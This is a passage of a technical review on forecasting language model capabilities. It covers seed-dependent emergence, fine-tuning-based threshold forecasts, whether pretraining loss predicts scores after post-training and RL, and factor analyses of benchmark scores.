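Most studies of scaling train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models at each size, changing only the random seed, which determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. They accept that continuous metrics remove many jumps, but write that a few abilities "remain stubbornly emergent". Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo count these as 8 percent of the BIG-Bench tasks with sharp jumps.

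In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues taught small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose a successful run always scores 90 percent and a failed one 0:

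| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model per size will probably see a jump somewhere in this range, but where it falls is partly luck.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. Models with a single layer never got the longer numbers right, however wide they were, although they made no errors at the lengths they were trained on. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, but most runs succeeded only at depths well beyond that.

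Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so for MMLU they started from Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10 percent, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25 percent accuracy expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all runs had an accuracy around or above 25 percent. The larger model reached this accuracy in every run with only 10 percent MMLU questions.

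The runs split in the same way on task loss, but their losses on the training text formed a single smooth peak. A developer probably could not have told from the training-text loss which runs had learned to answer the questions. This is hard to reconcile with a strict loss threshold. Du and colleagues could not have seen such a split because they had only one large run at each size.

However, resetting two layers of a small model only roughly approximates a new pretraining run, and much of the MMLU split concerns the answer format. Zhao and colleagues also found that larger models succeeded more reliably, so luck should matter most near a threshold.

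### Scores that fall before they rise

On some tasks, such as Hindsight Neglect, scores first fall and then recover as models grow. Researchers call the decline inverse scaling and the whole pattern U-shaped scaling. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues saw average accuracy fall over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

Average accuracy can also stay flat because opposite trends on easy and hard questions cancel. According to Berti and colleagues, Wu and Lo (2024) sorted MMLU questions by difficulty and found that accuracy on hard questions first fell and then rose with scale, while accuracy on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. If accuracy falls from 25 to 20 percent on the hard half of a test and rises from 35 to 40 percent on the easy half, the average stays at 30 percent. Once accuracy on the hard half starts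 to rise, the average can climb quickly. Wu and Lo therefore fit the two groups of questions separately.

### What loss reveals about a task still at chance

Suppose a developer's models have losses between 3.0 and 2.3, and all of them score 25 percent on a four-option test, the chance level. These results are consistent with a threshold of 2.25, a threshold of 1.9, or no model trained this way ever learning the task. They also don't show how fast scores would rise once the loss fell below a threshold. The developer has learned only that any threshold for this corpus, tokenizer and prompt is below 2.3.

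Loss is more useful when another series of models, trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, has already crossed the threshold. The developer can use a scaling law to work out the compute needed to reach that loss. With the refitted DeepMind formula and 20 training tokens per parameter, reaching a loss of 2.2 requires a model with about 5.6 billion parameters. Reaching 2.1 requires about 13 billion parameters and roughly five and a half times the compute. A small error in the threshold therefore causes a large error in the forecast of when the ability will appear.

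Other measurements can sometimes detect progress earlier. Shengding Hu and colleagues (2023) estimated tiny success rates by sampling a model's answers repeatedly, then used those rates to fit a scaling law for the task. Berti and colleagues note that the largest model in that work had only 2.4 billion parameters. The approach suits open-answer problems, where even one success in 10,000 attempts is informative. It is much less useful on a four-option test, where guesses are right 25 percent of the time. Scores on other benchmarks may also help, and Ruan and colleagues use capability dimensions this way.

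### Forecasting a threshold by fine-tuning

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gets more information from models that still perform at chance by briefly training them on the task. Fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than prompted models do, and training on more examples raises that loss further. Snell and colleagues measure this shift for different numbers of examples, then extrapolate to the few that fit in a prompt to estimate the loss at which prompted models begin to beat chance.

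They describe each curve as flat and then straight:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

L is the pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the loss at which the bend occurs. The position of the bend depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are fitted constants. To forecast the bend for a model that only sees examples in its prompt, they set D to the number of those examples. With invented constants k = 0.08, α = 1 and C = 1.75, and natural logarithms, the bends are:

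| Examples | Loss at the bend | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000, by fine-tuning | 2.30 | measured |
| 100, by fine-tuning | 2.12 | measured |
| 5, in the prompt | 1.88 | forecast |

A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.0 could measure the first two bends and forecast the third, even though the model still scores at chance when prompted.

They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a public series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if sentences are grammatical. The forecasts used only checkpoints of the smallest model, which scored at or close to chance on all four tasks. The two larger models eventually beat chance on all four, and the forecast bends were within 0.1 nats of the actual ones. By the DeepMind formula, 0.1 nats can represent a large difference in compute, so this is a generous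 definition of success, although many of the errors were much smaller.

The forecasts didn't reach very far ahead. Snell and colleagues left out their better checkpoints and tested whether they could still predict the bend. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could do so from models with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it, but on the other two tasks they needed models with about half. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's score on part of HumanEval from models with a thousandth of its compute, but those models were already past the threshold.

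Snell and colleagues also used the method to compare two OpenLLaMA series that differed only in their training corpus. Using loss on C4 text, they correctly forecast that the second series would begin to beat chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first.

Their most ambitious forecast concerns APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 solved only 0.16 percent. They estimated that a Llama-2 model would need about 325 billion parameters to begin solving them, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger Llama-2 model to check this against. They also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as operating software.

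Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the bend. It may speed up a change that more pretraining would eventually produce, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. If the second explanation is right, a model that scores at chance when prompted could do the task after fine-tuning on only a few hundred examples.

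## Does pretraining loss still predict ability after post-training?

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can change what a model can do without changing its pretraining loss, so many post-trained versions of the same base model can have the same loss but different scores. At best, pretraining loss can predict ability among models that went through the same post-training.

Even then, models may differ in how much they gain. A post-trained model's score is its base score plus the gain from post-training, and loss predicts the sum well only if the gains are similar or depend on loss themselves. Take three invented base models trained on the same text:

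| Pretraining loss | Base score | Gain from post-training | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.00 | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| 2.05 | 47 | 20 | 67 |
| 2.10 | 44 | 14 | 58 |

Pretraining loss correctly predicts how the base models rank, but not which model is best after post-training. This problem is especially likely with large models because their losses are close together, so a modest difference in gains from post-training can outweigh the difference in base scores.

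### Higher loss, better scores after fine-tuning

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found such reversals by varying the strength of weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, in proportion to the parameter's size. Many developers set this strength to 0.1. They pretrained models with different strengths and fine-tuned each on twelve tasks.

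| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Decay with the lowest loss | Decay with the best reasoning scores after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last row shows the clearest conflict. With a decay of 0.1, the model had a loss of 2.6088. Decays of 0.3 and 1.0 raised the loss to 2.6208 and 2.7064, yet both variants did noticeably better after fine-tuning. A developer choosing by loss would have rejected the variant with a decay of 1.0 by a wide margin. Its loss was about 0.10 higher, whereas doubling the parameters of a model this size would lower the loss by only about 0.08, according to the refitted DeepMind formula.

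Within each group, models with lower loss still tended to do better after fine-tuning, although no group had more than ten models and Han and colleagues call the correlations suggestive. The conflict disappeared for the largest model, where the same decay was best on both measures. Han and colleagues warn that for very large models trained for many steps, a much lower loss may matter more than the extra adaptability.

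The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment, produces a similar conflict. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining because this reduces the loss. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) compared the usual schedules with one that keeps the rate constant after a short warm-up. They fine-tuned every model on the same supervised data and tuned the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each. The table shows results for their models with 8 billion parameters, with scores in points relative to the best schedule that lowers the rate.

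| Schedule | Loss above the lowest | Base-model score | Score after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| Straight-line fall to zero | 0.000 | −1.8 | 0.0 |
| Cosine-shaped fall to zero | 0.008 | −2.3 | −0.1 |
| Cosine-shaped fall to a tenth | 0.009 | −2.2 | −0.3 |
| Straight-line fall to a tenth | 0.013 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| Constant, then a late fall to zero | 0.014 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
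| Constant, then a late fall to a tenth | 0.019 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The constant schedule had by far the highest loss and the best score after fine-tuning. Among the other six, ranking by loss gives almost the same order as ranking by final score, but ranking by the base models' benchmark scores gives a quite different order. The gaps are mostly under a point, so part of this agreement may be luck. Still, loss seems to have predicted final scores among similar schedules, but not when the recipe changed more sharply.

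In a model with 1 billion parameters, the constant schedule raised the loss by 0.071 but also raised the final score by 0.3 points. When Yano and colleagues trained a model of that size on 2 trillion tokens, the constant schedule's advantage after fine-tuning was 0.7 points. They didn't test reinforcement learning (RL).

### Why a better base model can be more fragile

Yano and colleagues attribute the reversal to sharpness, which measures how quickly the loss rises when the parameters move. If one changes every parameter at random by a typical amount s, then approximately

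loss after the change = loss before + ½ × s² × sharpness,

where sharpness is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the parameters. Lowering the learning rate during pretraining left models with two to three times the sharpness of those trained at a constant rate.

Suppose a sharp model has a pretraining loss of 2.00, and a flat one with a third of its sharpness has a loss of 2.07. A parameter change that adds 0.05 to the flat model's loss adds 0.15 to the sharp one's, so the sharp model ends up worse, at 2.15 against 2.12. If the change is half as large, the loss increases are a quarter as large, and the sharp model stays ahead, at 2.04 against 2.08. This is only a rough guide because fine-tuning doesn't move parameters at random, but it suggests that a low pretraining loss predicts ability more reliably when post-training changes the model little.

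Longer pretraining can have a similar effect. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of the public model OLMo-1B to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving on every task they tested up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3 percent worse than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2 percent worse on the ARC science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint pretrained on half as many tokens.

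These checkpoints came from one run whose learning rate fell during training, so the later checkpoints also had lower learning rates. The results of Yano and colleagues suggest that this could matter. Springer and colleagues therefore trained separate models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to each model's parameters. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise raised its perplexity on web text. When the noise was large enough, perplexity after adding it first fell with longer pretraining and then rose. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

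Springer and colleagues didn't see the reversal in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 2,300 for OLMo-1B at its best checkpoint, so the larger models may not have trained long enough. Meta trained Llama-3 8B closer to OLMo-1B's ratio, on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. It isn't known whether this ratio determines when the reversal appears. The harm from longer pretraining also varied with the task. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, its image scores kept improving with longer pretraining, while some of its scores on ordinary text benchmarks fell.

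Benchmark scores of base models can mislead in the same way. *No Second Run* (2026) ranks 13 checkpoints from one stage of a pretraining run, before and after a small amount of supervised fine-tuning. The best base checkpoint came third after fine-tuning, and the sixth best came first.

### A joint law for pretraining and reinforcement learning

RL reinforces successful attempts, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts, a batch of eight attempts contains a success about 15 percent of the time. At one success in 1,000 attempts, that falls to 0.8 percent. This is a reason to expect better-pretrained models to gain more from RL, but it doesn't show that pretraining loss is the right measure of how well pretrained they are.

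Testing this with ordinary language models would take many expensive runs, so Shen, Li and colleagues used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained transformers on human games written as tokens and fine-tuned them to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. They then trained the models with RL on chess puzzles, giving a reward of 1 for finding every move in the solution and 0 otherwise. The main experiments covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. The researchers scored each model by pass@1, the share of puzzles it solves in a single attempt.

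They fitted one formula to the results:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C ÷ C₀).

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute used for RL. C₀ is a fixed reference amount of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The function f gives the score a model reaches with C₀ of RL compute, and g gives how many points each tenfold increase in RL compute adds.

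For f, they chose an exponential curve. With the fitted constants, it is

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × exp(−12.85 × L).

A loss of 0.55 then corresponds to solving about 14 percent of puzzles of intermediate difficulty, a loss of 0.50 to 24 percent, and a loss of 0.45 to 43 percent. These losses are much lower than those for English text because the vocabulary has only 81 tokens and the next token is often easy to predict. In their separate scaling law for loss, the loss cannot fall below 0.412, which would cap the score at about 68 percent with that much RL compute.

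In this experiment, pretraining loss predicted scores after RL very well, and it predicted them better with more RL. The Spearman correlation between loss and score, which measures how closely their rankings agree, was −0.92 after supervised fine-tuning alone, −0.93 with little RL compute, and −0.99 with the most.

The gain per tenfold increase in RL compute, g, grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens (Pearson correlation 0.84). In refits that each left out one model size, ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to g, and ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points. The pattern weakened on the easiest puzzles, where the strongest models had little room to improve.

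To check the formula, Shen and colleagues left out each of the 36 runs in turn and predicted its scores from the others. The typical error was 1.0 points when they used the model's measured loss and 1.9 points when they predicted the loss from the model's size and number of training tokens. The error was 4.8 points when they predicted every run of the largest model from the three smaller sizes, which is a more realistic test for a developer who wants to forecast a bigger model.

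The chess results are compatible with the reversals from weight decay and learning rates. Shen and colleagues used one pretraining recipe, so their models differed in loss because of size and training tokens, whereas Han and colleagues and Yano and colleagues changed the recipe. Loss also has an advantage in predicting chess ability that it lacks for general language models, because the pretraining text consists of the same kind of moves that the puzzles require.

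### From chess to mathematics

Shen and colleagues then pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model with the OLMo-2 architecture on 200 billion tokens, 70 percent of them from a corpus of mathematical web pages. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens and trained each a little further with a falling learning rate. They then applied supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, followed by RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. As before, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, here on 500 held-out problems, and the fit between loss and score tightened with more RL compute. The gain from RL compute rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

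Shen and colleagues describe this as early evidence, and it is weaker than the chess evidence. Every checkpoint came from one run of one model, so lower loss always came with more training tokens, and the experiment can't show which of the two predicted the result. It also didn't test any model with a different data mixture or recipe.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, used a different predictor, the base model's pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It can detect rare successes that ordinary accuracy mostly misses. A model that solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts has a pass@32 of 48 percent on that problem.

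Bansal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RL directly to its checkpoints. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the share of GSM8K word problems solved in one attempt from about 2 to about 18 percent, although some early runs with other random seeds failed to improve. On both GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems, checkpoints with higher pass@k (the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts) before RL generally had higher pass@k after it. They suggest using pass@k to check whether RL will work, since measuring it takes little compute. They measured it on the benchmark's own questions, so a developer using pass@k instead of loss needs a suitable test for the target task.

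They also compared two ways of improving the base model for MATH: training a model with 4 billion parameters on the same text, and adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the original model's training. The larger model scored higher before and after RL but gained no more from RL than the original model did. Adding the extra text led to a substantially larger gain from RL. A loss averaged over general text would largely miss this difference, for the same reason that it misses rare skills.

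### Choosing a base model before post-training

Developers often can't afford to post-train every candidate base model, so they have to choose one beforehand. The choice is especially hard for software engineering because base models can't operate the tools that the tests require. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compares ten pairs of public base models and their post-trained versions. The post-trained models took SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in software repositories. Their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the base models' scores on one part of RepoBench, which tests completing code within a repository, but −0.39 with the base models' scores on HumanEval, another coding test. With only ten pairs, both figures are imprecise.

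A base-model score built to predict post-training results may do better. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) proposes one called RuDE, which broadly matched the ranking of three Qwen models after RL on HealthBench, a health benchmark. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so one match is weak evidence.

Past post-training runs can predict which problems a new run will improve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that an existing post-trained checkpoint's gains on each problem correlated with the new run's gains at 0.37 for one base model and 0.28 for another. The best signals from the base models alone reached 0.28 and 0.16. These modest correlations suggest that gains are partly shared across post-training runs. A developer post-training a new base model for the first time has no such checkpoint.

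### Predicting a ceiling instead of one score

Post-training recipes vary so widely that a single expected score may not mean much. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead estimate how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 existing checkpoints and more than 2,000 that they evaluated themselves, spanning 2022 to 2026.

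For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve of scores against the logarithm of pretraining compute, so that about 98 percent of post-trained models scored below it. The fitting procedure weighed a point above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below. They chose the 98th percentile over the single best score because outliers are common.

The table shows the boundary at 10²⁴ operations, a little under twice the compute DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

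| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary score | Change between neighbouring periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 82.8% | Some upward movement |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning | 70.0% | Small |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder questions in the style of MMLU | 56.3% | Small |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest competition problems in MATH | 53.9% | Clear upward movement |
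| MuSR | Reasoning over several steps | 53.5% | Small |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42.4% | Small |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curve was stable over time by dividing public leaderboard results up to March 2025 into four periods, fitting the curve on one period and checking it against the next. On the four stable tasks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On the hardest MATH problems, more than the intended 2 percent of newer models scored above the curve. Post-training on problems like those in the test may partly explain this.

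Using pretraining compute improved these forecasts only moderately. Averaged over the six tasks, the S-shaped curve missed its intended coverage by 2.2 percentage points in the next period, compared with 3.6 points for a constant ceiling that ignored compute.

A boundary that is stable from one period to the next can still shift over several years. In a second analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated the boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters at the earliest and latest dates in their data. It rose from 3 to 94 percent on the hardest MATH problems, and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, one of the stable tasks. They held model size fixed instead of compute, so part of the rise may come from developers training small models on more tokens.

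They also found that the boundary rises more consistently with compute than the scores of official base models do. This is partly expected because a high percentile taken over many models smooths out the peculiarities of individual models. The boundary also depends on which models people have post-trained. If a neglected type of model could do better with the same compute, the true ceiling is higher than the estimate.

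### Frontier models with unpublished losses

Developers rarely published the pretraining losses of their frontier models in 2025 and 2026. Outsiders can't recover these losses by running the finished models on ordinary text, because fine-tuning changes a model's loss on that text. In controlled experiments by Springer and colleagues, fine-tuning raised perplexity on web text, and raised it more in models that had been pretrained longer.

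Compute is the usual substitute for pretraining loss, but it has become a less reliable predictor of ability as the use of RL has grown. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less total training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025, but GPT-5 was stronger on most benchmarks. Heavier use of post-training is a likely reason, although better data or training methods could also have contributed.

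The chess formula shows how RL can make up for a higher pretraining loss. Its fitted curve puts a model with a loss of 0.55 about 10 points behind one with a loss of 0.50 at the same RL compute. If each tenfold increase in RL compute added 5 points (a made-up figure), the weaker model would need 100 times as much RL compute to catch up. Pretraining loss would still correctly predict which model scores higher at equal RL compute.

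Shen and colleagues also used their formula to work out how much of a developer's fixed budget should go to RL. The best share rose from about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 percent for one with 680 million. These are tiny chess models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a frontier developer should divide its budget. But if the share keeps rising with scale, pretraining loss and compute will describe a shrinking part of what went into a model.

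Zhang and colleagues fit an S-shaped boundary to the GPQA scores of closed frontier models whose compute is known. It was similar to a curve from a more flexible method, so the S shape seems reasonable for these models too. That comparison doesn't test whether the boundary would predict later models, and the boundary's horizontal axis leaves out RL compute.

Outsiders comparing closed models therefore have to rely mainly on benchmark scores and the capability dimensions computed from them. Post-training matters for that approach too, though Ruan and colleagues could use a base model's capability dimensions to predict how much it would gain from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

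## How many dimensions lie behind benchmark scores?

Outsiders who compare closed models by their benchmark scores often have more scores than they can use. Google, for example, released Gemini 3 with results on nineteen benchmarks. The more closely the scores move together, the fewer numbers per model are needed to summarize all nineteen. Published estimates range from one dimension to eight, and much of the spread comes from how researchers chose the models, the tests and the rule for counting dimensions.

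### Turning a table into one number

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They usually standardise each column by subtracting the benchmark's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. Every benchmark then has a variance of 1, so principal component analysis depends only on the correlations between the columns.

Take three benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair. The first principal component weights them equally, at 1/√3 each, because the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The variance of this weighted sum is (3 + 6 × 0.8) ÷ 3 = 2.6. (The 3 comes from the benchmarks' own variances, and the 6 from the three pairs, which each count twice.) The total variance is 3, so the first component holds 2.6 ÷ 3, or 87 percent of it. If the correlations are 0.4, its variance is 1.8 and its share 60 percent. For n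 benchmarks that all correlate at r,

share of the first component = (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n.

When the correlations differ from pair to pair, putting their average into the formula gives a lower limit on the share.

Suppose the average model scores 60 on each of the three benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 10, and one model scores 75, 70 and 68. Its standardised scores are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and its value on the first component is their sum divided by √3, or 1.91. Multiplying by the weight 1/√3 again gives an estimated standardised score of 1.1 on every benchmark, or 71 points. This estimate is off by 4, 1 and 3 points, and the other two components account for these differences.

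### Shared and unshared variance

Some of the variation in a benchmark's scores has nothing to do with any other benchmark. It may come from wrong answer keys, an odd format or luck. Principal component analysis divides up all the variance, including this part. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human test scores, tries to set it aside by assuming that

standardised score = loading × factor + a part specific to that benchmark.

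The loading measures how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor, and its square is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains. If one factor accounts for all the correlations, any two benchmarks correlate at the product of their loadings. For the three benchmarks above, each loading is then √0.8 = 0.89, and the factor explains 80 percent of the variance. The two methods differ more when the correlations are weak:

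| Correlation between each pair | First principal component | Single common factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 87% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 40% |
| 0 | 33% | 0% |

The first principal component of three completely unrelated benchmarks still explains a third of their variance, so the share it explains means little unless we know how many benchmarks were included.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, chose factor analysis because a single unusual benchmark can dominate a principal component. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, similarly criticizes Ruan and colleagues, who used three principal components. Kearns argues that components that ignore measurement error fit the quirks of the tests they came from. The choice between the two methods may hardly affect how models rank on the largest dimension. In one large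 sample, described below, models' scores on the general factor and on the first principal component correlated at 0.99.

With two or more factors, the solution isn't unique. Two factors define a plane, and any pair of axes in that plane reproduces the correlations equally well. Researchers usually rotate the axes until each benchmark loads mainly on one of them. This makes the factors easier to name but spreads the variance that all the benchmarks share over several factors.

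### Deciding how many to keep

A table with 12 benchmarks has 12 principal components, most of which explain little of the variance. One common cut-off, Kaiser's rule, keeps the components with a variance above 1, the variance of a single standardised benchmark. Another is to plot the variances from largest to smallest and look for the elbow where the curve flattens.

Parallel analysis compares the components with those of random data. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers with the same numbers of models and benchmarks, computes their components, and keeps a real component only if it is larger than its counterpart in, say, 95 percent of the random tables. The comparison is needed because unrelated columns of numbers correlate by chance, especially when there are few models. In a random table, the largest component has a variance of about

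(1 + √(benchmarks ÷ models))².

If benchmark scores were pure noise, the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix would be about 1.3 for 591 models and 12 benchmarks, but about 3.9 for 29 models and 27 benchmarks. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, so in the second case it would keep several components that are pure noise.

These rules can give different answers for the same table. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the first component explains almost 70 percent of the variance in a dataset called WILD, which is consistent with one general ability. But up to three components passed parallel analysis, and the paper used three dimensions to predict scores. In some cases, two dimensions or more than three gave better predictions.

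### Counts from one to eight

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed scores from HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of mostly small, freely available models. Ilić and Gilles Gignac followed up with a different set of models and tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) took its scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* both used principal components.

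| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method and counting rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis, Hull method (weighs fit against simplicity) | Three factors with 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | Factor analysis, several rules | One factor with 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis with a general and a narrower factor | General factor with 66% |
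| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Factor analysis, Kaiser's rule and an 85% variance target | Eight factors |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | Principal components, Kaiser's rule | One component with 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | One factor with 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 onwards | Principal components, parallel analysis | One component with about half, a second borderline |

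Later papers cite two figures from Ilić and Gignac, 85 and 66 percent. The 85 percent comes from the 2023 paper, in which 19 of the 22 tests were subjects within MMLU. The average correlation between the tests was 0.84, which gives 85 percent by the formula above. The 66 percent comes from the 2024 paper, which grouped questions into 12 broader tests with an average correlation of 0.73. By the same formula, a first principal component of those 12 tests would hold at least 75 percent of the variance. The published figure is lower because the model also includes a narrower factor for knowledge and reading tests, which accounts for some of the shared variance. This difference in method explains about half of the gap between the two figures.

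The 2024 paper also shows that one dominant dimension may not be enough to explain the scores. Parallel analysis suggested keeping a single dimension, but a one-factor model reproduced the correlations poorly, scoring 0.81 on a fit index where 0.95 is the usual standard. The version with the narrower factor and links between three pairs of similar tests scored 0.98.

Burnell and colleagues labelled their three factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Rotation made the first two factors' shares of the variance nearly equal, so that evenness is not evidence against a general dimension. The 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so a single principal component would account for at least 58 percent of the variance. The three factors fit the data poorly (0.61 on the index just mentioned), as Burnell and colleagues expected with only 29 models. A second, Bayesian analysis,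 which works better with small samples, gave nearly the same three groups of tasks.

The language-modelling factor matters for predicting ability from loss because three of its four main tasks measure bits per byte on ordinary text. It correlated at only 0.43 with comprehension and 0.22 with reasoning, probably because the sample mixed base models with post-trained ones. Instruction-tuned models tended to be worse at language modelling (correlation −0.50) and better at reasoning (0.44). The smallest of them, InstructGPT-ada, scored −4.00 on the language-modelling factor, far below any other model. In a sample of 29 models, one such outlier can influence a factor considerably.

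Eight factors is probably too many. Random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks would give a largest component of about 3.4, so a cut-off of 1 can count noise as factors. Maimon and colleagues report that their factors stayed stable when they changed the set of tasks or models, but they don't claim that eight is the only correct number. They asked language models to name the factors, and some of the groupings are surprising. For example, the factor called "precision and fidelity" includes both mathematics problems and judging whether a summary is faithful.

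### Why the counts differ

The share of variance that the first component explains can change with the choice of models, even when the benchmarks stay the same. Suppose each benchmark score is a model's general ability plus an independent part specific to the benchmark, which has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the models range from weak to strong and general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points, any two benchmarks correlate at 100 ÷ (100 + 25) = 0.8. If the models are of similar strength and that standard deviation is 4 points, the correlation is 16 ÷ (16 + 25) = 0.39. With three such benchmarks, the first component explains 87 percent of the variance in the first case and 59 percent in the second.

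Epoch AI publishes correlations between benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks (its notes also give 15), the median rank correlation is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (One passage swaps these two figures, probably by mistake.) Epoch AI cautions that the correlations depend substantially on the range of models on each benchmark. METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task models can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those in much the same order. Fiction.liveBench includes only models released since December 2024, so other tests are more likely to rank its models differently.

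The choice of benchmarks matters just as much, since a factor can only reflect abilities that the tests measure. Haznitrama and colleagues found loadings above 0.76 for all ten benchmarks in their study. But when they gave ten models visual pattern puzzles adapted from a human intelligence test, the scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but a table of scores that included several such puzzles might well have produced a second factor. Ilić and Gignac likewise warn that the lack of spatial tasks in their tests may have inflated the general factor.

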